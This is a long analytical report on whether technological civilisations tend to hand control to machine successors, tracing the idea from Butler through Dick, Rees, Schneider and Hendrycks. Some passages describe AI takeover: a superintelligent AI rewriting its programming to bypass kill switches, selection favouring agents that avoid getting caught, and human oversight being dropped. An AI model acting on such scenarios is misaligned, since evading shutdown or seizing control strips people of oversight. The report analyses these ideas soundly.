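# Whether technological civilisations tend to produce artificial successors

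## What does it mean to say that civilisations produce artificial successors?

Some astronomers, philosophers and computer scientists hold that intelligence regularly passes from living beings to the machines they build, wherever technology arises. A technological civilisation is a society able to build computers and send radio signals. The only one astronomers know of is human civilisation, which counts as a single case even though it contains many nations. An artificial successor is a machine intelligence that takes over control of most decisions and resources from its biological makers, and that continues after them or without depending on them. The succession claim is that most technological civilisations that last long enough produce artificial successors.

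A civilisation that has gone through this change is postbiological, meaning that living organisms no longer carry most of its intelligence. Humanity has not gone through it and may never do so. Statisticians call such a case censored, because the observer has to describe it before the outcome is known. Anyone who makes the succession claim is therefore generalising to a whole class of civilisations from a single one that has not gone through the change.

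### Construction, takeover, continuation

To produce artificial successors, a civilisation must build machines at least as able as its own members (construction). Those machines must come to control the civilisation's decisions and resources (takeover), and they must carry on while their makers die out, dwindle or merge with them (continuation). Takeover need not be violent, since people might gladly hand over one responsibility at a time.

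Each step can happen without the next. A society could build very able machines and keep them as servants for good. Machines could run a planet and still need people to mine the ore and mend the power stations, in which case the end of the people would be the end of the machines too. So the probability of succession is a product:

P(succession) = P(construction) × P(takeover, given construction) × P(continuation, given construction and takeover)

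If each of the three factors is 0.8, their product is about 0.51, so someone who finds every step quite likely should be close to undecided about the whole. The product is 0.73 if each factor is 0.9, and 0.34 if each is 0.7. "Most" requires a product above one half, so three equal factors must each exceed about 0.79. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of the three factors.

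The probability of takeover has to be estimated for civilisations that already have such machines, which may differ considerably from civilisations in general. If a single pressure, such as competition between states, drives all three steps, a civilisation that has taken one step is more likely than average to take the next. Multiplying separate estimates of each step for civilisations in general will then give too low a probability.

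The phrase "which last long enough" excludes civilisations that perish before they could build successors. If half of all technological civilisations perish early, 0.51 among the survivors becomes 0.26 among all. The phrase can also make the claim impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a civilisation without successors has not lasted long enough. Steven Dick (2003) avoided this problem in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* by writing that a civilisation that survives for more than 1,000 years after entering the age of electronic computers will almost certainly have made the transition. Humanity is some eighty years into that period, so the test of his version on Earth is about nine centuries away.

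### From Butler to Schneider

The idea is older than the computer. In an 1844 novel, Benjamin Disraeli described the "machines making machines" of industrial Manchester as a mystery. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thought about self-reproducing machines, follows the theme from Disraeli through Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859), which gave writers a mechanism by which machines might evolve as well as multiply.

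Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin among the Machines* as a letter in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. He asked what creature would follow man as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat them well because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. If mankind vanished, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without other animals, or worse. Butler allowed that machines might one day reproduce unaided, but thought that day remote. His letter thus describes machines coming to rule over people, but leaves open whether they could survive without them. It ends with a call to destroy every machine at once.

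It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. In 1865 he published a rival picture in which machines are additional limbs of the human body, and on that view a civilisation full of machinery has only grown, not produced a successor. He later worked the material into chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he explained that he had only been showing how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. George Eliot took the thought further in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), whose narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves while the human race degenerates and dies out. Her version includes all three steps, as well as the worry, which philosophers still discuss, that the machines might not be conscious.

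Butler and Eliot wrote about the Earth. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) extended the idea to other planets. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) that any biological society that sets out to build highly intelligent automata "must resign itself" to living wholly under their rule. They thought the only way to avoid this was to keep the machines much less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. This is a strong claim about takeover, but it assumes that the automata will be built.

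The last chapter of *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), by the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and the American Carl Sagan, discusses artificial intelligence and galactic civilisations. Shklovskii and Sagan remarked that the slowness of interstellar radio would matter less to very long-lived machines than to creatures that live for decades. Dick judges that their thesis about machines was very general and got lost among chapters that assumed biological aliens. He adds that SETI researchers looked almost exclusively for biological societies for the next forty years.

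Some writers outside SETI continued to discuss the idea. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), Arthur C. Clarke wrote that science had brought man to the point where he "may create his own successor". He imagined a future in which perhaps a million people live as a rare and probably nomadic species on a planet they no longer dominate. In *Xenology* (1979), Robert Freitas thought it probable that many extraterrestrial races would develop advanced artificial intelligence, because "if we can do it, so can ETs." This reasoning addresses only whether they could build it, and leaves open what would happen afterwards.

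Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the fullest account of the later steps in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw the human race being "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He said the change would be complete when machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, tasks much like those for which Butler's machines still needed people. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec regarded the prospect with some pride and called the machines the children of our minds.

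Moravec, too, was writing about the Earth. Dick, a historian of astronomy, extended the argument to the whole universe, on the premise that societies improve intelligence wherever they can. He proposed no new mechanism and openly relied on Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he added that over millions or billions of years other civilisations might already have done what Moravec expected on Earth. In Nautilus in 2016, the philosopher Susan Schneider wrote that the passage from living to synthetic minds "may be a general pattern" that has repeated itself many times across the universe. She named Dick, Paul Davies, Martin Rees and Seth Shostak among those who also think the universe's greatest intelligences may be postbiological.

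Writers have spent a century and a half making the idea that civilisations produce artificial successors more precise. But Schneider acknowledges that the human experience is the only example, and all the other writers extrapolated from it too, so their agreement should carry about as much weight as one careful argument.

### What could happen instead

Succession is one of several possible outcomes. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The consultancy blog Innovation Vista sorts them into groups: people and superintelligent machines coexist, something prevents such machines from being built, machines replace humanity, or humanity dies and nothing replaces it. Machines replace humanity in two of the twelve scenarios, but this is no reason to give that outcome a probability of one in six, because Tegmark chose the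 scenarios for their variety and did not sample them from a population.

| Outcome | Who decides | Can the machines go on alone? | Succession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such machines | The makers | There are none | No |
| Machines remain tools | The makers | Perhaps, but they do not rule | No |
| Lasting coexistence | Both | Either way | Only if machines hold most decisions and resources |
| Merger through implants | People with machine parts | No, a living brain is still necessary | No, or not yet |
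| Merger through copied minds | Minds running as software | Yes | Yes |
| Common extinction | Nobody | No | No |
| Machines outlast or outgrow their makers | The machines | Yes | Yes |

Authors disagree most about the middle rows. Kurzweil expects people to choose to have their brains scanned and live on as software. Dick counts this as a route to the postbiological universe and suggests stretching the word "humanity" to cover artificial descendants. A reader who believes that a copied mind is the same person may object that nobody has been succeeded. This objection concerns personal identity, and an outside observer would still find machines where there used to be organisms. Implants are different as long as the living brain remains indispensable, and Dick places such hybrids in a transitional stage, between 100 and 1,000 years into the life of a technological civilisation.

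Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the contrast between biological and synthetic is not sharp, and she would apply the term to a mind that became superintelligent through purely biological enhancement. Under the definitions in this report, such a creature is still a living organism, so it does not count as an artificial successor. An estimate of how many civilisations become postbiological in her sense will therefore be higher than an estimate of how many produce artificial successors, even if the people making the estimates agree on all the facts.

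Conversely, apparent coexistence can hide a takeover. In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Innovation Vista classes this as peaceful coexistence, but the AI makes the decisions. If it could also manage without its subjects, it has succeeded them by the definition above, however content they are. Butler's machines, which keep humans as well-treated pets, fall short of succession only because they cannot do without them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton has made the milder suggestion that in certain contexts it might be fitting to regard AI systems as citizens rather than tools. A society of human and machine citizens has no successor as long as neither group holds most of the power, though such a balance may not last.

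A machine that destroys its makers and then breaks down has taken over without continuing, so it belongs in the row for common extinction. A civilisation might also never build the machines, because it forbids them, forgets how, or sees no point. Olev Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, doubts the more basic assumption that technological civilisation is the last stage of intellect wherever intellect evolves. He argues that a sufficiently capable mind would not need a technological civilisation.

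### Tendency, necessity and what exists now

The claim that civilisations tend to produce artificial successors allows for exceptions. Butler made a stronger claim when he wrote that no truly philosophic mind could question the coming supremacy of the machines, as did MacGowan and Ordway when they used the word "must". A single civilisation that built highly intelligent automata and kept control of them would refute MacGowan and Ordway, but it would barely weaken a claim about most civilisations. A general tendency also does not determine what will happen in our own civilisation. The computer scientist David Duvenaud warns that people may lose their place in shaping the world as AI grows more capable. Yet according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he does not think this is inevitable, and he proposes countermeasures that include oversight, regulation and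 stronger means for people to organise. A person can consistently believe that civilisations tend to produce artificial successors and work to make their own an exception.

A still weaker claim is that succession happens somewhere. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Galactic Civilizations* (2003), David Grinspoon says that even if it does not happen on Earth, one can imagine that effectively immortal machines exist on some planet, and that it would be hard to argue otherwise. Given enough planets he may well be right, but the claim could be true even if only one civilisation in a million produced artificial successors.

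Several of the best-known statements are about which civilisations exist at present, not whether most civilisations produce artificial successors. Rees argues in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* that any intelligence we detect would far more likely be inorganic, because the organic stage is so brief. Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reports that Shostak considers intelligent extraterrestrials more likely to be machines than organisms. UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015) reports Schneider's belief that the most advanced civilisations are probably postbiological, and Dick puts the share of civilisations that are still biological at one in a million. Machines that last very long could form the majority today even if few civilisations ever made any. They could also be rare today despite nearly every civilisation having made them,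 if they were short-lived. Evidence for one statement therefore supports the other only with an assumption about lifetimes.

### Base rates, observers and the Drake equation

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, and it serves as a starting probability for a new case. If 3 in 100 drivers of a certain age have an accident each year, an insurer who knows only a customer's age starts with a 3 per cent chance of an accident and adjusts it after learning more.

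A reference class is the set of cases that someone, such as an insurer, treats as similar when estimating a rate. An insurer could group a customer with residents of the same town or with owners of the same car, and each class may give a different rate. The choice is much harder for civilisations, because the obvious class has one known member and any larger class includes things that are not civilisations in the required sense. The term also means the set of observers among whom one counts oneself when reasoning from the fact that one exists and is, for example, a biological being.

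An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Everyone who looks into their family tree finds that all their ancestors had children. This is weak evidence about how common childlessness was, since people who died childless have no descendants to trace them. In the same way, a civilisation's unbroken record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because extinct civilisations have no one left to examine their records.

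The Drake equation estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying rates, fractions and a lifetime:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. fl is the fraction of those planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence follows, and fc is the fraction of planets with intelligent beings on which they develop technology. L is how long a technological civilisation lasts or stays detectable. If the other factors multiply to about one new civilisation a year, N equals L in years, so a lifetime of 10,000 years gives 10,000 civilisations at any moment. There is a single data point for L, and Dick concludes from it only that L is at least 100 years.

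The Drake equation has no factor for succession. Dick includes the machine stage in L, so a civilisation that hands over to its machines has not ended and may last for a very long time. Someone who wants to know how long biological societies last would stop counting at the handover, and could get a much smaller L from the same history.

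## Why would intelligence pass from organisms to machines everywhere?

A state or species that refuses to build intelligent machines may lose to a rival that builds them. Several other arguments for the succession claim don't depend on competition, so they would apply even on a planet with a single peaceful government. They are based on the age of the galaxy, the limits of brains, the dangers of space, and how quickly computers followed radio.

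### Dick's argument from cosmic time

Dick gives the most complete of these arguments. SETI researchers often suppose that extraterrestrials are older and wiser than we are, but he complains that they still picture beings much like us. He asks for what he calls Stapledonian thinking, after the British writer Olaf Stapledon, whose novels followed biology and culture over astronomical periods. His argument then runs as follows:

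1. The oldest technological civilisations could be billions of years old.
2. A technological civilisation can last much longer than 100 years.
3. In the long run cultural change overtakes biological change, and it drives intelligence as high as it can go.
4. Machines can equal or exceed the intelligence of their makers.
5. So if technological civilisations typically last more than 1,000 years, machines probably carry most of the intelligence in the universe.

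Dick estimates that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. Allowing five billion years for intelligence to evolve, as on Earth, he concludes that the first intelligent beings could have appeared some 7.5 billion years ago. In our own galaxy, he estimates that intelligence could be four to five billion years old. Other astronomers he cites give ages from 1.7 to 8 billion years, although the lowest figure is a median rather than a maximum. These differences hardly matter, because the argument needs only thousands of years. The age of the galaxy also has no bearing on whether civilisations tend to produce successors. The tendency could be just as strong if every civilisation had only recently invented radio, though nobody would have seen its effects yet. Great age supports the further claim that the change has already happened in most places.

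The lifetime premise is also modest. By Dick's figures, an asteroid or comet large enough to bring down civilisation hits the Earth about once in 300,000 years, a risk of about 0.3 per cent per millennium. War is harder to assess. Dick thinks it too pessimistic to suppose that a man-made catastrophe would end civilisation everywhere, and he cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that ours has a 70 per cent chance of lasting five more centuries. If the same risk applied to the following five centuries, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be 49 per cent. Leslie is more hopeful about the later period, and believes that a civilisation that survives the first five centuries could last for millions of years.

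Dick's argument rests mainly on cultural change. The capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, while culture has gone from stone tools to computers. To predict where culture is heading, Dick adopts what he calls the Intelligence Principle. According to this principle, the effort to preserve, increase and pass on a society's knowledge and intelligence drives cultural change more than anything else, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He sees the principle at work wherever people seek better education, information or technology to gain an advantage. Genetic engineering could also raise intelligence, but the structure of the human brain limits how much, so he expects AI to dominate. Biotechnology and nanotechnology would help to build AI, and spaceflight would spread it.

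Dick derives three stages from this, counted from the time a civilisation enters the age of electronic computers. It is biological for less than 100 years, a mixture of genetically engineered people and human-machine hybrids between 100 and 1,000 years, and postbiological beyond 1,000 years. By this count, humanity is about to enter the mixed stage. The boundaries are round numbers based on what Moravec, Kurzweil and other experts expected to happen on Earth. In the same paper, Dick writes that "a few hundred or a few thousand years" might be enough. A civilisation has to survive long enough to design, build and launch the machines, but neither astronomy nor biology fixes that period at 1,000 years.

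Dick acknowledges that he is assuming machines can match their makers. He expects this assumption to "prove increasingly true" the more time engineers have, but more time helps only if the task is possible. The philosopher John Searle, the best-known opponent he cites, denies that running a program is enough to give a machine a mind. Even if Searle is right, succession could still happen, because a machine that understands nothing might run an economy well.

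### From "can be improved" to "will be improved"

Dick acknowledges that his central premise is weak because there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution. Even a good theory, he says, could not predict our own future, much less that of extraterrestrials. Without one, he writes, we can only extrapolate current trends using very general evolutionary ideas. He adds that a change in human thought as great as the birth of Western science could make the forecast wrong.

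The Intelligence Principle is most plausible when applied to knowledge. People do try to learn more, although every society neglects some affordable ways to do so, such as good schooling for all its children. But Dick says he chiefly means the intelligence of a species, which depends on its brain. His evidence is that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other hominids and came to dominate the planet. Natural selection produced that result without anyone deciding on it. No society has deliberately raised the intelligence of its whole species, so the principle has no recorded instance in the sense Dick chiefly means.

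Someone must also want the improvement, be able to pay for it, and be free to go ahead when others object. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick discusses this argument and admits that biotechnology is tame compared with what AI might do. He replies that such objections leave out cultural evolution and may weaken over time "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself." This reply assumes the principle that Fukuyama's position calls into question. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, builds on the same principle but concedes more than Dick, saying that nobody can tell in advance whether religion or philosophy would lead an alien culture to reject such a future.

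Civilisations might turn to machines for longer life rather than greater intelligence. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) traces the postbiological hypothesis to a presumption that culture necessarily leads to non-biological intelligence, because such intelligence offers the longevity that every being desires. However, a machine that outlives people does not extend their lives unless they can move their minds into it. The wish for long life is therefore a reason to copy minds into machines or improve medicine, but a poor reason to build independent machines.

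Intelligence may not always be worth having either. The same paper opens its discussion with Arthur C. Clarke's joke that "It has yet to be proven that intelligence has any survival value." The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković has examined a more serious version of this idea from Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002). He connects it with adaptationism, a working hypothesis in evolutionary biology that explains organisms' traits by their usefulness. If adaptationists are right, a civilisation's intelligence could decline in comfortable surroundings once it no longer brought any benefit.

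Even if the Intelligence Principle holds without exception, it gives a reason to expect only that civilisations will build intelligent machines, and a further argument is needed to show that the machines will take over. A civilisation that builds brilliant machines and keeps them as tools increases the intelligence available to it just as surely as one that hands power to them.

### The limits of brains

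In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, that we may already be close to those limits, and that electronic computers don't face them. They conclude that machines will far outdo human thinking, possibly within one or two centuries, and could go on evolving for billions of years. Human-like organic intelligence would generally be "just a brief phase, before the machines take over."

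Neuroscientists have found limits of this sort. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Larger brains need longer axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, and these must also be thicker for signals to arrive on time. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up the signal by only about 40 per cent.

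Making the fibres thinner creates a different problem. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single protein valve that opens by accident can then set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

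Yet Laughlin thinks brains are more likely to face diminishing returns than a hard limit. Each further gain would require more resources than the last, but a rich civilisation might accept that. It could also get round the limits of single brains by joining them together. *The Limits of Intelligence* gives the example of honeybees, which act as a collective that is smarter than its members.

Rees and Livio overstate the contrast when they exempt computers, because the compromise between information, noise and energy applies to computer chips too. When transistors shrink to about 10 nanometres, the chance presence or absence of one boron atom can make them unpredictable. Machines have an advantage because engineers can throw a design away and start again, whereas evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old. Schneider adds, in Nautilus, that transistors run at gigahertz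 speeds, millions of times faster than neurons, which peak at about 200 hertz, and that people can back up an AI, modify it, or run it in many places at once. Aeon's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016) adds that machine brains need not fit through a birth canal or run on 20 watts.

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf sees the brain's 20 watts as an advantage of biology. The blogger Kanigan (2016), in *miracle all of it 8*, quotes his estimate that uploading one person with the computers of the time would take roughly the output of the Three Gorges Dam, the largest hydroelectric plant in the world. Uploading all 7.3 billion people then alive would take at least 140,000 petawatts, about 800 times the solar power that reaches the top of the atmosphere. That is about 19 gigawatts per person, or about a billion times what a brain uses.

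Thirty doublings of efficiency would close a gap of that size. This would take 60 years at one doubling every two years, or 300 at one every ten years, unless physical limits stopped the improvement first. Scharf's figures are therefore a good objection to forecasts of imminent uploading but a weaker one to Dick, who allows 1,000 years. They also describe copying a human brain, and a machine that thinks differently might need far less power.

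Even if machines become much better thinkers than the people who built them, it does not follow that they will replace those people. Rees and Livio claim that machines will outthink us and will take over, but they give no premise that connects the two claims. The most obvious premise is that the best thinkers end up in charge, but in human societies the cleverest people seldom rule. The premise may be truer of machines that are as far ahead of us as we are of a comb jelly, which is Rees and Livio's comparison, but that would require a separate argument that the lead will be so large.

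### The hardships of space

Miletić bases his argument on space travel. He reasons that disasters, including ecological ones that a species brings on itself, constantly endanger life on any planet, and that the survival instinct will therefore push every sentient species to settle elsewhere. Because conditions in space are lethal to carbon-based life, a civilisation that wants the best chance of survival must develop something that can endure them. He considers an intelligent machine the most probable solution.

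Machines have practical advantages over organisms. According to The Space Review, a machine needs no breathable air, food or sleep, it does not get lonely, and its operators can shut it down for long periods and restart it. Afflictor quotes Scharf as saying that a machine might live forever and copy itself perfectly, and that self-designing forms of life could adapt to an alien world in a single generation, though he goes on to question this argument. Rees and Livio suggest that electronic minds might prefer deep space to a planet, since they would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere and could build very large structures more easily in zero gravity.

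The physical premise is strong, at least for organisms like those on Earth. The claim that every species will want to leave is weaker, because a cautious civilisation could instead protect its planet by deflecting asteroids and looking after its climate. A civilisation can also send machines into space and stay in charge of them, as people have done with robotic probes to every other planet in the solar system. The explorers Miletić describes are self-reproducing probes that carry their designers' goals and marks of their designers' culture.

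Distance does weaken control, however. A machine 100 light years away would receive the reply to a request for instructions 200 years after sending it, so it would have to make nearly all decisions itself. If such machines multiplied and settled many planetary systems, they would eventually hold most of the civilisation's resources. That would be succession in the full sense, even though their makers still lived undisturbed at home with everything they had before.

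This argument depends on the machines continuing to expand, which Ćirković's *Against the Empire* (2008) gives reasons to doubt. He describes expansion as a consequence of biological evolution, not an intrinsic property of life or intelligence, and expects most biological motives, perhaps all, to disappear in the postbiological phase. Rees and Livio also say that the machines might lead "quiet, contemplative lives." If they are right, the machine branches of a civilisation could stay small.

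### The short window between radio and AI

Schneider and Shostak argue from timing. Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots* reports Schneider's "short window observation" that a society able to transmit radio signals is probably not far from upgrading its own biology. Shostak expects computers within fifty years of radio and AI probably fifty to a hundred years later, after which brains are "an outdated model." The SETI Institute has similarly written that "We are engineering our successors," and that we are likely to do so within a century or two of developing radio transmitters and lasers. In The Conversation, Rees suggests that cyborgs, made through genetic modification and technology, could be a transition to fully artificial minds, much like Dick's mixed stage.

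| Source | Clock starts with | Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | Electronic computers | The civilisation is postbiological | Over 1,000 years |
| Shostak, in Gizmodo | Radio | Engineers invent AI | 100 to 150 years |
| SETI Institute | Radio transmitters and lasers | Engineers build machines with general intelligence | One or two centuries |
| Schneider, in Nautilus | No starting point given | The civilisation becomes postbiological | Perhaps a few hundred years |
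| Rees, in The Conversation | The present, on Earth | Inorganic intelligence overtakes or transcends humans | Perhaps one or two centuries |

These figures agree less than they seem to because they refer to different events. Shostak and the SETI Institute date the construction of AI, which could come centuries before machines held any power. Schneider's window, as Gizmodo describes it, ends when a society starts to upgrade its own biology, at which point it would still consist of organisms.

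The timetable also fits the Earth because it is based on the Earth's history. Radio dates from the 1890s and the electronic computer from the 1940s. There is some reason to expect computers to follow radio elsewhere, since the first electronic computers used vacuum tubes developed for radio. Nothing comparable connects the first computers to a machine that can replace its makers. The SETI Institute draws conclusions for SETI on the explicit assumption that "something similar happens to other technological societies."

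Shostak's main claim, that a detected signal would probably come from machines, depends little on the accuracy of his timetable. Even if a civilisation's window before it builds machine successors lasted 10,000 years, that would be one part in 100,000 of its life if it survived for a billion years. But the shortness of the window matters only for civilisations that build successors, and one that never does would remain biological for as long as it lasted.

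Schneider's claim about the most advanced civilisations is narrower than the succession claim. In UConn Today, she says that such civilisations might now be vastly smarter than we are insofar as they "survived their technological maturity." In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) adds that they will tend to be superintelligent, exceeding the best human-level intelligence in every field. If "advanced" is a measure of intelligence and machines can become far more intelligent than organisms, machines will rank as the most advanced even if very few civilisations ever made them.

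### Laws of nature or facts about one species

Physics supports the premise about the hazards of space and part of the premise about brains, for which there is also evidence from many species. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have brains that look nothing alike, yet their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement. This suggests that the arrangement has little room for improvement. But all these brains are made of the kind of cell that evolved on Earth some 600 million years ago, and life elsewhere may have started with something better or worse.

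The premises about what societies want and do rest on narrower evidence. The Intelligence Principle, the drive to settle space and the step from radio to AI all come from observing humans, mostly over the last few centuries.

*The Entropy Principle and the Influence of Sociological Pressures on SETI* (2010) tries to derive a more general argument from thermodynamics. It treats human evolution as the survival of the fittest replicators, including organisms, devices and even ideas, and links natural selection to the second law of thermodynamics. It tentatively defines intelligence as the artificial making, by existing replicators, of a "radically new and fundamentally different" kind of replicator. Every intelligent species then makes new replicators, but this is true by definition, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a species that builds telescopes goes on to build self-reproducing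 machines. The new replicators also do not have to displace the old ones.

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury adopted Dick's principle and suggested that postbiological evolution may be the seventh "megatrajectory," the next in a series of great changes in the history of life. The comparison makes the change look less exceptional, but the six earlier changes all happened on one planet, and even there they don't guarantee a seventh.

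### Nature again, or a partnership

Ćirković (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, notes that few people have considered whether postbiological forms are final. He argues that in a broad range of scenarios the trend will reverse, and culture will become part of the living universe again, until its products are "indistinguishable from the natural environment." He compares this to an expanding Klein bottle, a closed surface on which inside and outside are continuous. He offers the idea as a radical speculation. It is compatible with the succession claim, since he accepts the passage to machines and doubts only that it is the end. Dick also says that AI may not be the last product of cultural evolution.

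The merging could also begin before machines take over. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) applies Schroeder's maxim that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature" to civilisations that have stopped growing. Their technology would repeat or extend their planet's natural cycles instead of drastically changing them. *A World of Views* (2014) defines the postbiological stage primarily as a blurring of the natural and the artificial, in which technology shapes structures of biological origin more than natural evolution does. A civilisation could reach that stage with its original members still in charge.

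In the Aeon essay *Where Do Minds Belong?*, Scharf (2016) grants that the logic behind cosmic machine intelligence looks solid on the surface, but asks whether living things are compelled to become ever smarter and more robust. His alternative is to turn back from machine fantasies to "a quieter but more efficient, organic existence" (quoted in Afflictor). The essay's subtitle suggests that intelligence could have been moving back and forth between living beings and machines for aeons.

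If such cycles occur, the share of civilisations that are postbiological at any moment depends on how long each phase lasts. If civilisations spent 10,000 years as machines for every 90,000 as organisms, only a tenth would be postbiological at a given time, even though all of them had been machines at some point. Efficiency is a reason to return to biology only if brains keep their advantage over computers, and engineers might remove that advantage. Scharf's later remarks are more favourable to the idea that machines replace organisms. In The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, he wonders whether biological intelligence is "a fleeting thing" that transforms into machine intelligence, but calls the idea "quite a leap."

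The physicist Frank Tipler expected machines to keep serving their makers. According to Dick, Tipler argued that extraterrestrials, if they existed, would have colonised the galaxy with self-reproducing machines as intelligent as humans but still controlled by a biological species. In 1994 he predicted that machines at least as intelligent as humans would exist within about thirty years, and thought they would improve our well-being without necessarily taking over.

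The standard reply, which Schneider gives in Nautilus, is that a superintelligent AI could rewrite its own programming and bypass safeguards such as kill switches. Many people worry that this control problem can't be solved, but Schneider hopes that researchers will create safe systems, so she does not treat the loss of control as certain. The disagreement with Tipler is partly about how intelligent the machines are, since a species that can control machines as intelligent as itself may be unable to control far more intelligent ones. His view also requires control to last as long as the civilisation does.

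A recent alternative avoids the choice between servants and masters. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes AI's emergence as a major evolutionary transition. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry use this term for a change in which entities that could once reproduce independently join into a larger one that divides labour among its parts and reproduces only as a whole. One example is the cell with a nucleus, whose mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. Noema's *After The Human* also rejects a sharp division. It calls the notion of artificiality "misleading" and presents AI as the latest extension of the process by which life becomes more diverse and complex.

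Whether the machines could carry on if every human died is a factual question, even if it is unclear whether to call them "artificial". After a transition of the kind that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry describe, they could not, just as mitochondria cannot live outside the cell. People and machines would have become one organism, so neither could be the other's successor.

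## Could a civilisation choose not to build its successors?

Someone could accept all the arguments from brains, space and cosmic time and still expect people to consider being replaced and decide against it. The usual reply is that states, companies and armies make such decisions, rather than civilisations as a whole, and that they do so while watching their rivals. A group that holds back may lose to one that goes ahead.

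### How competition could hand power to machines

The argument from competition runs as follows:

1. A civilisation contains several groups that compete for wealth, security or territory.
2. A group gains an advantage over its rivals by handing more of its work and decisions to capable machines.
3. No authority can make all the groups hold back.
4. So groups that hold back either imitate their rivals or lose ground to them, until machines make most of the decisions.

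A civilisation could build successors without anyone wanting more intelligence for its own sake, although Dick's Intelligence Principle requires that desire. It could do so even if every group would prefer that no one had started.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a general form of this argument in 2015. He defends a version of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology, though scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. He thinks determinists and their opponents can both be right, depending on the scale. At a small scale, inventors, customers and officials choose among many possible designs. Over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition eliminates the choices that weaken those who make them. If Dafoe is right, histories that show people choosing among designs are weak evidence against the succession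 claim, which is about whole civilisations over long periods.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, describes how this could happen with AI. In its scenario, companies first give AI agents routine work because they are cheaper and more reliable than employees. People check the results carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save money. They then give the agents vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals outcompete any company or country that resists.

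Hendrycks argues that selection also acts on the machines. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better and users will copy it more often. He calls the successful agents selfish because of their effects, without implying bad intentions. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), even an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs counts as selfish, because it reduces human control.

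Hendrycks's scenario fills a gap in Rees and Livio's argument between machines outthinking people and machines taking over. People give the machines power in order to keep up with other people, so the machines need not seize it. Hendrycks calls the scenario speculative and proposes remedies. His optimistic alternative avoids the bad outcome by removing the competition. In it, a single trustworthy laboratory supplies everyone with AI at a reasonable price, so nobody has much reason to develop a rival version.

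Competition explains why machines would take over better than it explains how they would continue without people. The machines would still depend on some manual jobs done by people, and competition would lead companies to automate those jobs only if machines could eventually do them more cheaply.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and other social systems through incremental progress in AI, without any single transformative advance. A civilisation might then never face a moment when it could refuse, because each step would look like an ordinary improvement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A society that interrupted progress would escape these scenarios, so the assumption partly settles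 in advance whether restraint is possible.

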